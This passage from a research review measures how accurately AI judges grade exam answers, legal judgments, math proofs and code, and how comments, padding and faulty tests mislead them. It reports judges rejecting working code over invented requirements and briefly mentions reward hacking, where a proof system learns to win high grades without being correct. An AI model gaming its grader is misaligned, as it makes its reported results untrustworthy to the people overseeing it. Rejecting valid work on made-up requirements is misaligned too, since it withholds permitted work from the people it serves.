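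The task was easier than most grading in several ways. The judge saw all four options, so it could compare the proposal with the right answer even if it couldn't have recalled that answer. The wrong option was chosen at random, whereas a model that makes a real mistake tends to choose the most tempting one. The questions were also public by 2025, before these judges came out, so the judges may have seen them in training. GPT-6.1's 96% is therefore best read as an upper estimate for factual grading without a reference answer. Older open judges score much lower. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 77.4% for M-Prometheus-14B on 1,440 responses to multilingual exam questions, even with reference answers in the prompt.

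### Errors inside longer answers

A judge assessing a proposed exam option has only one claim to check, but in a summary or an essay it has to find the false claim among true ones. Liu and colleagues ran two tests closer to the second situation, both with human labels. In one, the judge assessed whether each of 2,034 sentences from longer answers was relevant and supported by the retrieved passages. In the other, it assessed whether each of 968 summaries was faithful to its source article.

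| Balanced accuracy (%) | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed exam answers | 89.6 | 82.9 | 96.1 |
| Sentences against retrieved passages | 69.0 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| Summaries against the source article | 85.9 | 84.9 | 79.2 |

GPT-6.1's score dropped by 17 to 23 points even though the prompt now contained the text it needed, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop. Part of it probably comes from the labels, since the instructions count a sentence as unsupported if it changes the certainty or nuance of the passage, and people disagree about when it does. The judges also had to notice small distortions in otherwise sound text, and a model can be mediocre at checking prose this way even if it knows nearly every fact in an exam.

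Researchers can get cleaner labels by planting errors. They take an answer, break it deliberately, and see whether the judge's verdict changes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) runs a test of this kind with fallacies on judges from 2024 and 2026, and shows how to allow for a judge that sometimes changes its mind at random. Let $b$ be the share of broken answers to which the judge doesn't react, and $C$ the share of verdicts that stay the same when nothing in the answer has changed. A verdict on a broken answer can stay the same because the judge missed the error, or because it reacted and a random change cancelled the reaction:

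$$\text{share unchanged} = bC + (1-b)(1-C)$$

Suppose 40% of a judge's verdicts stay the same after the answers are broken. If the judge repeats itself only 70% of the time, solving for $b$ gives 25%, so the raw 40% overstates how much it missed. If it repeats itself 99% of the time, $b$ is almost 40%. The median 2026 judge in the study reached 99% in the tests that included the fallacies, so for current models an unchanged verdict on a broken answer almost always means the judge missed the error.

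A judge can find a fallacy without knowing any particular fact, though, because a fallacy is a flaw in reasoning. Liu and colleagues' exam items are closer to planted factual errors, since they replace a right answer with a false one and change nothing else. GPT-6.1's balanced accuracy in English was 97.3%, so it missed at most 5.4% of the false answers. But these were bare options, without the supporting prose that can make a planted error harder to notice.

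### A legal exam

Expert subjects combine long answers with obscure facts. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public procurement, and candidates for membership must write a judgment on an invented case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B-v2.6, a Polish open model, on the 2025 exam. The exam's official committee graded the models' judgments. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also graded them, using criteria that the researchers drew from the committee's documents.

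Each cell gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Part of the mark (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
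| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

A pass required 50 points and no fundamental errors. The committee failed all three answers. GPT-4o's marks averaged 63 points higher, enough to pass all three on points. The committee's marks for the best and worst answers were 29 points apart, while GPT-4o's were only 5 points apart, and GPT-4o ranked Claude's answer above GPT-4.1's.

GPT-4o and the committee differed most on legal provisions, where GPT-4o had to decide whether the laws cited exist and apply to the case. It received only the criteria and the answer, so it had to check Polish procurement law from memory. Claude's answer cited articles that don't exist, and GPT-4o gave it 28 out of 30 where the committee gave it zero. The committee's other two zeros had different causes. Bielik's answer repeated provisions from the case description without interpreting them, and GPT-4.1's did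 much the same and added irrelevant case law. GPT-4o also missed that Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal it was deciding, which a careful reader could notice without legal knowledge.

The sample is tiny, with three answers to one case, one committee and one LLM judge. Some details of the committee's feedback are hard to reconcile. As Karp and colleagues report it, the committee faulted Claude's answer for naming one adjudicator where there should have been three, and GPT-4.1's for naming several where the case required one. The study is good evidence that an LLM judge can be wrong by 60 points or more on expert work, but it can't show how often that happens or whether a judge from 2026 would do the same.

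Human examiners can also disagree widely. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached an acceptable conclusion but never cited the decisive section of the code. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All three models noted the missing section in their explanations, so these newer judges disagreed with the harshest examiner only about how many points to deduct for it. Another Polish committee might likewise have given more than zero, though it is unlikely to have given as much as 28.

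*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, adds safeguards that the Polish comparison lacked. It gives its three judges (GPT-oss-120b, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) the case and a reference solution, and takes the median of their scores. The judges also grade three control answers per case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. The last two should get low scores however well written they are. A judge that gives 85 points to an answer worth 8 would probably give them high scores too, and the developer would notice the problem before using any of its scores.

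## How well do judges detect errors in mathematics?

A judge can usually find an error in mathematics by working through the solution, so it seldom needs to know obscure facts such as dates or statutes. The difficulty depends on which of three tasks the designers set.

The easiest task is deciding whether the final answer is right, since the judge can ignore the working. Finding the first wrong step is harder, because the judge has to follow all the working, and a reference solution may use a different method. Suppose a solution to the divisibility question counts 15 multiples of 6 and 13 multiples of 8, subtracts 4 and gets 24. The two miscounts cancel out, so a judge checking only the final answer should accept the solution, but one looking for the first wrong step should reject it at the count of multiples of 6.

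Grading a proof is even harder. Suppose the task is to prove that, for every positive integer $N$, the number of integers from 1 to $N$ divisible by 6 or 8 is $\lfloor N/6 \rfloor + \lfloor N/8 \rfloor - \lfloor N/24 \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. A model's proof only checks the formula for $N = 100$. The formula is true and the arithmetic is correct, so the judge has to notice that the proof lacks an argument for every other $N$. The judge also has to decide how much detail a proof needs.

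### Checking the final answer

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the easiest judging task, comparing a solution's final answer with the known correct answer. Each judge received the question, the correct answer and a student model's solution, with instructions to ignore the reasoning. Two student models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, each answered 32,412 questions. About half were mathematics, and the rest were multiple-choice questions on science and general reasoning.

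A program checks which answers are right. It extracts the student's final answer and, for the competition problems in the MATH dataset, compares it with the known answer in several ways. The simplest way is to compare the text. Another is to use SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to test whether the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero, so that $x^2+2x+1$ and $(x+1)^2$ count as the same answer.

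The best judges did well on mathematics when they replied with a single word. Qwen3-14B agreed with the program on 98.9% of the school problems in GSM8K and 94.1% of the MATH problems. Of the 13 judges tested both ways, 8 gave worse verdicts when they reasoned first. Qwen2.5-3B's agreement fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school problems. According to Laddha and colleagues, it followed the student's plausible steps to the wrong verdict, even though the correct answer was in its prompt.

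When the three best judges (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B) made a mistake in these one-word verdicts, it was an acceptance of a wrong answer roughly 60 to 65% of the time. That is a share of the judges' mistakes, whereas a false acceptance rate is a share of the wrong answers. Suppose a judge makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 answers, and 60 of them are acceptances. If 500 of the answers were wrong, it accepted 12% of them. If only 100 were wrong, it accepted 60%. In general,

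$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{share of mistakes that are acceptances} \times \text{error rate}}{\text{share of answers that are wrong}}$$

The student models' scores and the dataset sizes imply that about 31.6% of the answers were wrong. Phi-4 disagreed with the program on 10.45% of all answers, so it accepted roughly 20 to 21% of the wrong ones and rejected 5 to 6% of the right ones.

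Those rates are weak evidence about mathematics, because about 61% of Phi-4's mistakes came from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, and only 22% came from the three mathematics sets. Even if every mistake it made on mathematics was accepting a wrong answer, it would have accepted only about 14% of the wrong mathematics answers.

The HellaSwag mistakes are also suspicious. The three best judges all scored between 79.3% and 79.6% on that task. Such similar scores might mean that the program sometimes misread the student's choice, in which case some of the "false acceptances" were correct verdicts. Laddha and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the common sense that the task demands, but a judge with the right option in its prompt should need very little of it.

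A larger judge makes very few mistakes of this kind, even on much harder problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare final answers with reference answers on problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The judge has to recognise, for example, that "all real numbers except −4" is the same answer as $(-\infty,-4)\cup(-4,\infty)$. Measured against human grades, Gemini accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones.

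Without a reference answer, the judge has to solve the problem itself, and the 2026 models are much better at this than earlier ones. On JudgeBench, which includes competition problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro misjudged fewer than 4% of all pairs. For school and ordinary competition problems with a short answer, most of the gap between judging with and without a reference has closed, at least when the judge can compare a right answer with a wrong one.

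### A right answer with a missing case

A correct final answer is weak evidence that the solution is correct. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected solutions with correct final answers to recent competition problems and had people check the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores for final answers, but requiring a valid proof as well cut Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

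An error of this kind appears in a solution that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to a problem from the 2024 IMO shortlist, which Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, describe. The problem asks which real numbers $\alpha$ make

$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

a multiple of $n$ for every positive integer $n$. The answer is the even integers. Claude was trying to prove this by ruling out every other number, so it was heading for the right answer.

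To check the argument, write $\alpha = m + \beta$, where $m$ is an integer and $0 \le \beta < 1$. For $n = 2$ the sum is $3m + \lfloor 2\beta \rfloor$. This is even only if $m$ is even and $\beta < 1/2$, or $m$ is odd and $\beta \ge 1/2$. For $n = 3$ the sum is $6m + \lfloor 2\beta \rfloor + \lfloor 3\beta \rfloor$, and requiring a multiple of 3 narrows the ranges further. Two possibilities remain:

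- $m$ is even and $0 \le \beta < 1/3$, which includes the even integers themselves;
- $m$ is odd and $2/3 \le \beta < 1$.

Claude's solution states that if $\alpha$ is not an even integer, then $m$ is odd and $\beta$ is at least 2/3. It omits the case of even $m$ with $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1/3, so it doesn't cover $\alpha = 0.25$.

Claude's final answer is correct even though its solution doesn't prove it, so a judge can't expose this gap by looking for a counterexample to the answer. For $\alpha = 0.25$, the sum at $n = 4$ is $0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1$, which is not a multiple of 4. The same argument works for the whole missing case. At the first $n$ for which $n\beta \ge 1$, the sum is $m \times n(n+1)/2 + 1$, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$ because $m$ is even. To reject the step, a judge has to list the possible cases itself and compare them with the ones in the solution.

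ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step, but the human annotators rejected it because of the missing case. They also objected that Claude used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how the multiples of an irrational number spread out, without specifying the estimate or the choice of $n$. In another solution, Seed-OSS-36B accepted a general claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved for only one input, the same mistake as checking the divisibility formula only at $N = 100$.

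### Finding the wrong step

*ProcessBench* (2024), the standard early test of error detection in mathematics, gives a model a problem and a numbered solution. The model must identify the first wrong step, or answer −1 if there is none. Faulty calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications all count as errors. The test covers only the first error because later steps can follow validly from a false premise, which makes it debatable whether they are wrong.

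The ProcessBench test has 3,400 solutions, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The test scores judges by F1, the harmonic mean of their accuracy on faulty solutions and their accuracy on fully correct ones. F1 drops sharply if either accuracy is low, so a judge that accepts everything scores zero. In the first results, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview scored about as well as GPT-4o but below o1-mini, an early reasoning model. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the test for process reward models, which are trained to score each step.

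Naming the right step doesn't prove that a judge understood the error. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that correctly flagged step 2 of a solution to a handshake-counting problem but then "corrected" the answer to 22, when the true answer was 12. The researchers therefore also required a correction that led to a valid solution.

Hard2Verify is a harder test, for which Pandit and colleagues collected solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from ten olympiads, with a focus on 2024 and later. Annotators spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, using the official solutions for reference. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake or lacked proper support. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right, but only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions were right throughout.

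The 29 judges saw no reference. Pandit and colleagues report each judge's balanced accuracy $A$ and the harmonic mean $H$ of the same two accuracies, on right steps and on wrong ones. Together these determine the pair:

$$A \pm \sqrt{A(A-H)}$$

The table shows the resulting error rates. For GPT-5, the formula gives the two rates but not which is which.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy (%) | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Right steps rejected (%) |
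|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 6 or 21 | 21 or 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 21 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 38 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 56 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 86 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 90 | 2 |

The weaker judges accept nearly everything. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 58.0 on ProcessBench but only 2.5 when it had to find the first error in Hard2Verify. Even GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of only 70.6% on that task. This rose to 76.7% when it labelled every step and the first one it marked wrong counted as its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved more, from 52.5% to 66.1%, perhaps because labelling every step makes the model read more closely.

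When the three models that wrote the solutions judged their own work, they usually labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a judge that called every step correct would score the same as the share of steps that are correct, and to beat that score it only has to catch more errors than the number of correct steps it rejects. The result is therefore weak evidence that a judge can be weaker than the model it checks. The ranking of the judges roughly follows how well they solve hard problems, which points the other way.

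### Grading a whole proof

The most favourable evidence on proofs comes from the Open Proof Corpus. Its 13 human graders, who had reached the International Mathematical Olympiad or the final stages of selection for it, marked more than 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two graders, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each grader was wrong about 5% of the time.

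On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time and Grok 4 88.3%. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude from this that the best judges are about as good as people at this task. GPT-5 did almost equally well when it was shown the official solution, scoring 89.0%. Older models did much worse. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, less than the 64% a judge would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of the proofs were correct.

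Luong and colleagues found much lower scores on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written solutions to 30 advanced problems. The judge sees only the problem and the solution, and must grade the solution as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. Each grade applies to about a quarter of the solutions. Three judges took both tests.

| | Open Proof Corpus, two labels (%) | IMO-GradingBench, four grades (%) |
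|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83.1 | 54.0 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 44.3 |
| Same label every time | 64 | about 25 |

Some of the drop comes from having four grades to choose from, and some from the harder problems. But the judges also confused grades that are far apart in points. The four grades are worth 7, 6, 1 and 0 points. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had only confused 7 with 6 or 1 with 0, its average error would have been at most about 0.8 points. Its average error was actually 2.1 points (30.2% of the scale), so it must often have given nearly full marks to a failed proof or failed a nearly perfect one. The average error for o3 was 1.4 points.

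Judges grade proofs better when they have more information, although individual grades remain unreliable. Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and a marking guide, and had it grade proofs by 14 models. The models' average grades correlated closely with their averages from human experts, at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But averaging over 30 problems hides many individual mistakes. The judge sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct but unconventional solutions. Luong and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside human graders.

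*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) adds some newer evidence in the judge's favour. Its researchers built a system for writing olympiad proofs and ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and then with Gemini 3 Pro. Experts who graded the proofs blind gave scores highly consistent with those from the automatic grader, which again had reference solutions and marking guides. The researchers warn that a large gap between the two sets of scores could be a sign of reward hacking, where the system learns to write proofs that get high scores from the grader without being correct.

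An imperfect judge can still help choose among proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem in a hard set and then pick the best. Choosing a proof that it had labelled correct raised the share of valid proofs from 26% to 36%, and comparing the proofs in pairs raised it to 47%. A model may also judge its own work less accurately. The model o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83.1% of the whole test set.

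The proof-grading scores above are all for 2025 models. 2026 models would probably do better, since judges that solve more problems also tend to catch more errors, but a higher score on final answers doesn't show how often a model would notice a missing case. Even the human labels are doubtful for research-level proofs, such as those in the benchmark *IMProofBench* (2025). Several people independently graded its answers to 43 questions, and in some of their disagreements, one grader had rejected a proof because they didn't know that a theorem it cited exists and applies.

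## Can a judge tell whether code works by reading it?

A program, like a proof, is wrong if it misses even one case. Developers usually look for missed cases by running the program on test inputs. But a project may have no tests for the code, and running the code can take a lot of setup. A judge that only reads the code needs neither tests nor setup, but it is useful only if it can find the errors.

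The Python function below reads well but has a bug.

```python
def hottest(temps):
    """Return the highest temperature in the list, or None if it is empty."""
    if not temps:
        return None
    highest = 0
    for t in temps:
        if t > highest:
            highest = t
    return highest
```

The code correctly returns 19 for `[12, 19, 15]`, and it handles an empty list. But it returns 0 instead of −3 for `[-8, -3, -5]`, because `highest` starts at 0 and no temperature below zero can replace it. Starting `highest` at `temps[0]` would fix the bug.

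To find the bug, a judge has to infer that the function should work in freezing weather, which the description doesn't mention. It then has to think to try a list with nothing above zero and trace `highest` through the loop. A judge that traces only the first list will accept the function. A judge that infers too much, such as that the function should skip text entries as well, will reject even the fixed version.

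### Picking the working program from a pair

*CodeJudge-Eval* (2024), an early test of 12 models, showed that a model could write a correct program for a task and still misjudge other programs for the same task. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs, compared with the 42 coding pairs in JudgeBench. Its problems come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. Models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the programs, and the contest tests determined which were right.

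The judges chose between two candidates in three tasks, picking the correct program, the correct repair of a broken program, or the test case with the right expected output. They saw each pair in both orders, and the score is the average of the two results, so guessing gets 50%. General-purpose models were told to write their own answer before judging.

| Pairs judged correctly (%) | Programs | Repairs | Test cases | Average |
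|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |

The top four are reasoning models. Qwen3-8B, one of the smallest models in the test, beat Self-Taught-70B, which Meta trained specifically as a judge. The 2026 models would probably score higher, as they do on JudgeBench.

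Judges had more trouble catching stronger models' mistakes. Twelve of the judges averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 62.1% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a judge, Gemini scored 90.5% on Claude's programs and 72.9% on its own. Gemini's mistakes may be subtler, but the problems kept for it may also be harder, because CodeJudgeBench, like JudgeBench, keeps only problems that the model writing the answers sometimes fails.

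Judges did much worse when they scored each program separately on a scale of 1 to 5. Qwen3-32B gave the correct program a higher score in 39.5% of pairs and a lower one in 11.4%. In the other 49.2%, the two scores were equal.

### Accepting or rejecting a single program

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured both kinds of mistake on over 700 short Python tasks. Each task has a correct solution and a buggy version, and the judge is asked whether the code meets the requirement, yes or no. The table covers two of their three task collections.

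| Mistakes (%) | HumanEval: wrong accepted | HumanEval: right rejected | MBPP: wrong accepted | MBPP: right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 26.2 | 3.7 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 | 25.6 | 10.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 | 57.3 | 3.6 | 74.7 |

These judges caught most of the bugs but rejected a lot of working code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no better than GPT-4o on HumanEval and worse on MBPP, though it was released more than a year later. The judges had to answer yes or no and couldn't trace the code in their replies, which may have made all of them less accurate.

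When GPT-4o was also asked for an explanation and a fix, its false rejection rate rose from 26.2% to 73.2% on HumanEval and from 35.9% to 87.9% on MBPP, while its false acceptance rate dropped to nearly zero. GPT-4o had to give its verdict first, so the explanation couldn't have influenced it. The explanation and fix were required only if the verdict was no, which may have biased GPT-4o toward finding a fault.

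Jin and Chen sorted the reasons behind 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2% of them, the judge claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would reveal it. In another 14.1%, the judge invented a requirement, like the text entries in the temperature example. A developer can quickly check a rejection of `hottest` that cites the input `[-8, -3, -5]`, but a vague complaint about its logic is much harder to use.

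Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found instead that judges often accepted wrong programs. The small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs for 120 LiveCodeBench problems, and about 70% of its valid programs failed hidden tests. As a judge, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of these wrong programs, while Gemma-3-12B accepted 60.0% and Qwen3-8B accepted 25.7%. All three judges accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, more than twice the share expected if their mistakes were independent.

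These programs contained errors that a model had made naturally on contest problems, whereas Jin and Chen's bugs were small faults in simple functions. A code judge's error rate also depends on the prompt as well as the model. When Zhou had Llama and Mistral judges grade the same set of programs, they rejected too many with a strict prompt and accepted too many with a lenient one.

Zhou also tried best-of-N sampling, in which Qwen3-1.7B wrote sixteen programs per problem and used its own verdicts to select one. Compared with a single attempt, this raised the share of selected programs that the judge approved from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

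### Patches to real projects

A contest problem states its requirements in full and its solution is a self-contained program, but a patch to a large project depends on code that the judge may not see. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, deal with this by splitting the work between two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the project as it was before the change and writes a checklist, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, then reads each patch and marks every item as met or not. The score is the weighted share of items met.

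For `hottest`, the checklist might give weight 1 to returning `None` for an empty list, 3 to finding the highest of several positive temperatures, and 3 to finding the highest when all are negative. The buggy function would then score (1 + 3) / 7, or 0.57.

Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real Python projects. On the 400 issues with both passing and failing patches, a random passing patch outscored a random failing one 82.6% of the time on average, counting ties as half. So the scores are useful for ranking, but 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one. Even the projects' own accepted fixes averaged only 0.814, and 9.4% of them scored below 0.5.

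In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches for each issue in the same set, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Its choices resolved 78.2% of the issues, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models. A perfect selector would have resolved only 84.4%, so the judge achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

Judges do better when they don't have to infer the requirements. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 could read the reference patch and the test code, and it explored the project without running anything. Its verdicts matched the real test results 93.0% of the time, compared with 80 to 87% for judges that made a single call without exploring. Some of the remaining mistakes came from assuming what a function did instead of tracing it.

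Some coding errors are factual errors. A program may import a library that doesn't exist, and nothing in the surrounding code shows that the name is invented. In the initial data for *Delulu* (2026), each of four frontier judges accepted the real import and rejected the fake one in less than 56% of cases. But Claude Sonnet had written the fakes, and nobody had yet checked them by running the code, so some may have worked.

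### Changing only the surface

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether judges react to features that don't affect how a program runs. They took 200 right and 200 wrong human-written contest solutions in each of five programming languages and removed all the comments. They made one change at a time, such as adding a comment or replacing every variable name with 24 random letters. The six judges were models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows how two of them did on Python.

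| Mistakes (%) | GPT-4o: wrong accepted | GPT-4o: right rejected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36.9 | 15.3 | 19.3 | 35.8 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 49.0 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| Comment: expert author | 39.2 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| Random variable names | 44.6 | 12.7 | 31.0 | 27.0 |
| Comment: beginner author | 29.0 | 20.4 | 13.2 | 46.8 |
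| One unused function | 32.8 | 22.3 | 19.8 | 39.3 |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 17.5 | 39.5 | 14.5 | 51.3 |

The comment "correct code" made both judges accept more programs, whether correct or incorrect. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% in every row, so the changes affected how readily it accepted code much more than how well it told right from wrong. This bias is still a serious problem when a judge compares two programmers, because the one who writes more confident comments gets a higher score. The last row is less clear-cut, since a human reviewer would also object to comments that misdescribe the code.

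More padding had a larger effect. When Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions to each Python program, Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate rose from 36.5% to 53.4%. Having the model write test cases before scoring, without running them, helped only partly. On unchanged programs, this cut false acceptances from 36.5% to 30.3% but raised false rejections from 20.3% to 36.2%. The "correct code" comment still raised false acceptances to 37.0%.

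Developers can remove comments before judging, and this seems to lower accuracy only slightly. The twelve judges tested by Jiang and colleagues averaged 70.3% with comments and 69.3% without, though the paper calls this loss significant.

Text outside the program can also sway a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added notes about each candidate to the prompt without changing the code, for example that 90% of developers preferred its style. A note about irrelevant features such as rich formatting affected their GPT-based judge most, cutting its accuracy on test cases from 77.5% to 62.5%. The other two judges were small Qwen models, so the study doesn't show how strongly such notes affect the best 2026 models.

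A judge's accuracy may also depend on who wrote the code. The judges in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) consistently underrated the correctness of human-written code and overrated that of model-written code. The human-written and model-written programs were different, so style may not be the only cause.

### When the tests are wrong

Most of these studies count a program as correct if it passes every test. If the tests only ran `hottest` on `[12, 19, 15]` and `[]`, the study would label the function correct. A judge that rejected it because it fails in freezing weather would be right, but the study would count this as a false rejection.

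Suppose a share $f$ of the programs labelled right are really wrong. If a judge truly rejects a share $r$ of right programs and accepts a share $a$ of wrong ones, including the mislabelled ones, then

$$\text{measured false rejection rate} = (1-f)\,r + f\,(1-a)$$

If $f = 25\%$, the hypothetical judge from the first section, with $r = 5\%$ and $a = 40\%$, would appear to reject 19% of right programs. A perfect judge would appear to reject 25% and so would look worse.

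The size of $f$ depends on the tests, and contest tests are fairly thorough. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports on 216 repairs that passed LiveCodeBench's tests but differed from the known solution, of which only 4 were wrong. It also cites an earlier estimate of 6.5% for newly written programs. At 6.5%, a perfect judge would still score about 97% on CodeJudgeBench, so wrong labels explain little of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 18% error rate.

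*SWE-Proof* (2026) checks patches to real projects with formal proofs and finds that about a quarter of those that pass every hidden test are still flawed. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) describes one way this happens. The tests for a bug used only a null value, so a patch that handled null and nothing else passed.

Tests can also be too strict. *AInsteinBench* (2025) describes tests that require a particular implementation and so fail other valid fixes. Gerek and colleagues report that a 2026 OpenAI audit of difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks found such tests, as well as tests for features that the issue never mentioned. When a judge correctly accepts a valid patch that fails these tests, its verdict is scored as a false acceptance.

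Adding tests helps with weak suites, but the new tests may be faulty themselves. On 120 of 257 problems in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), model-generated tests reduced the share of wrong programs that passed. On 134 problems, they also failed some programs previously labelled correct. Some of those programs had bugs that the old tests had missed, while others failed because the new test was invalid.

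### What tests leave out

A patch can pass every test and still be a bad change. It might weaken an existing test, rename things across the project, add an unnecessary dependency or alter a function that other programs rely on. Gerek and colleagues' checklist has items for this kind of damage. Scores on these items alone barely predicted whether a patch passed its tests, with a passing patch outscoring a failing one 58.3% of the time. We would expect this if the items measure something other than whether a patch passes, but the researchers validated their scores only against tests, so it isn't clear how accurate the judgments on these items are.

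A reader can also say which requirement a patch misses, and can consider inputs that the test authors never tried. Test results also don't show whether code is easy to maintain. In the temperature example, a reviewer might point out that `max(temps, default=None)` does the whole job in one line and fixes the bug. Test results can't show whether a judge gives good advice of this kind, so researchers would have to compare its comments with those of experienced programmers.

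## Why do judges score fluent wrong answers above terse correct ones?

A judge that prefers a fluent wrong answer may have missed the error, or it may have detected the error but given more weight to length, detail or tone. For example, a judge might rank a four-paragraph explanation that omits a subtraction and reaches 28 above a response that gives only the correct answer, 24. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the judge missed the omission or scored the explanation higher despite it. Telling the judge to consider only correctness will help only if it detected the error.

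Asking a judge two questions about the same pair of answers helps show whether it missed an error or noticed it but discounted it. In separate calls, the judge says which answer is better overall and which is more correct. Suppose it prefers the wrong answer overall in 40 of 100 pairs. If it names the right answer as more correct in 30 of those 40, it discounted the error in 30 pairs and missed it in 10.

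The split is imperfect because polish can also make an answer look more correct, much as the comment "correct code" swayed the code judges that Moon and colleagues tested. A judge that picks the wrong answer on both questions may therefore have missed the error because of the style. To measure that influence, researchers have to vary the style while keeping the content the same.

### What judges notice and what they weigh

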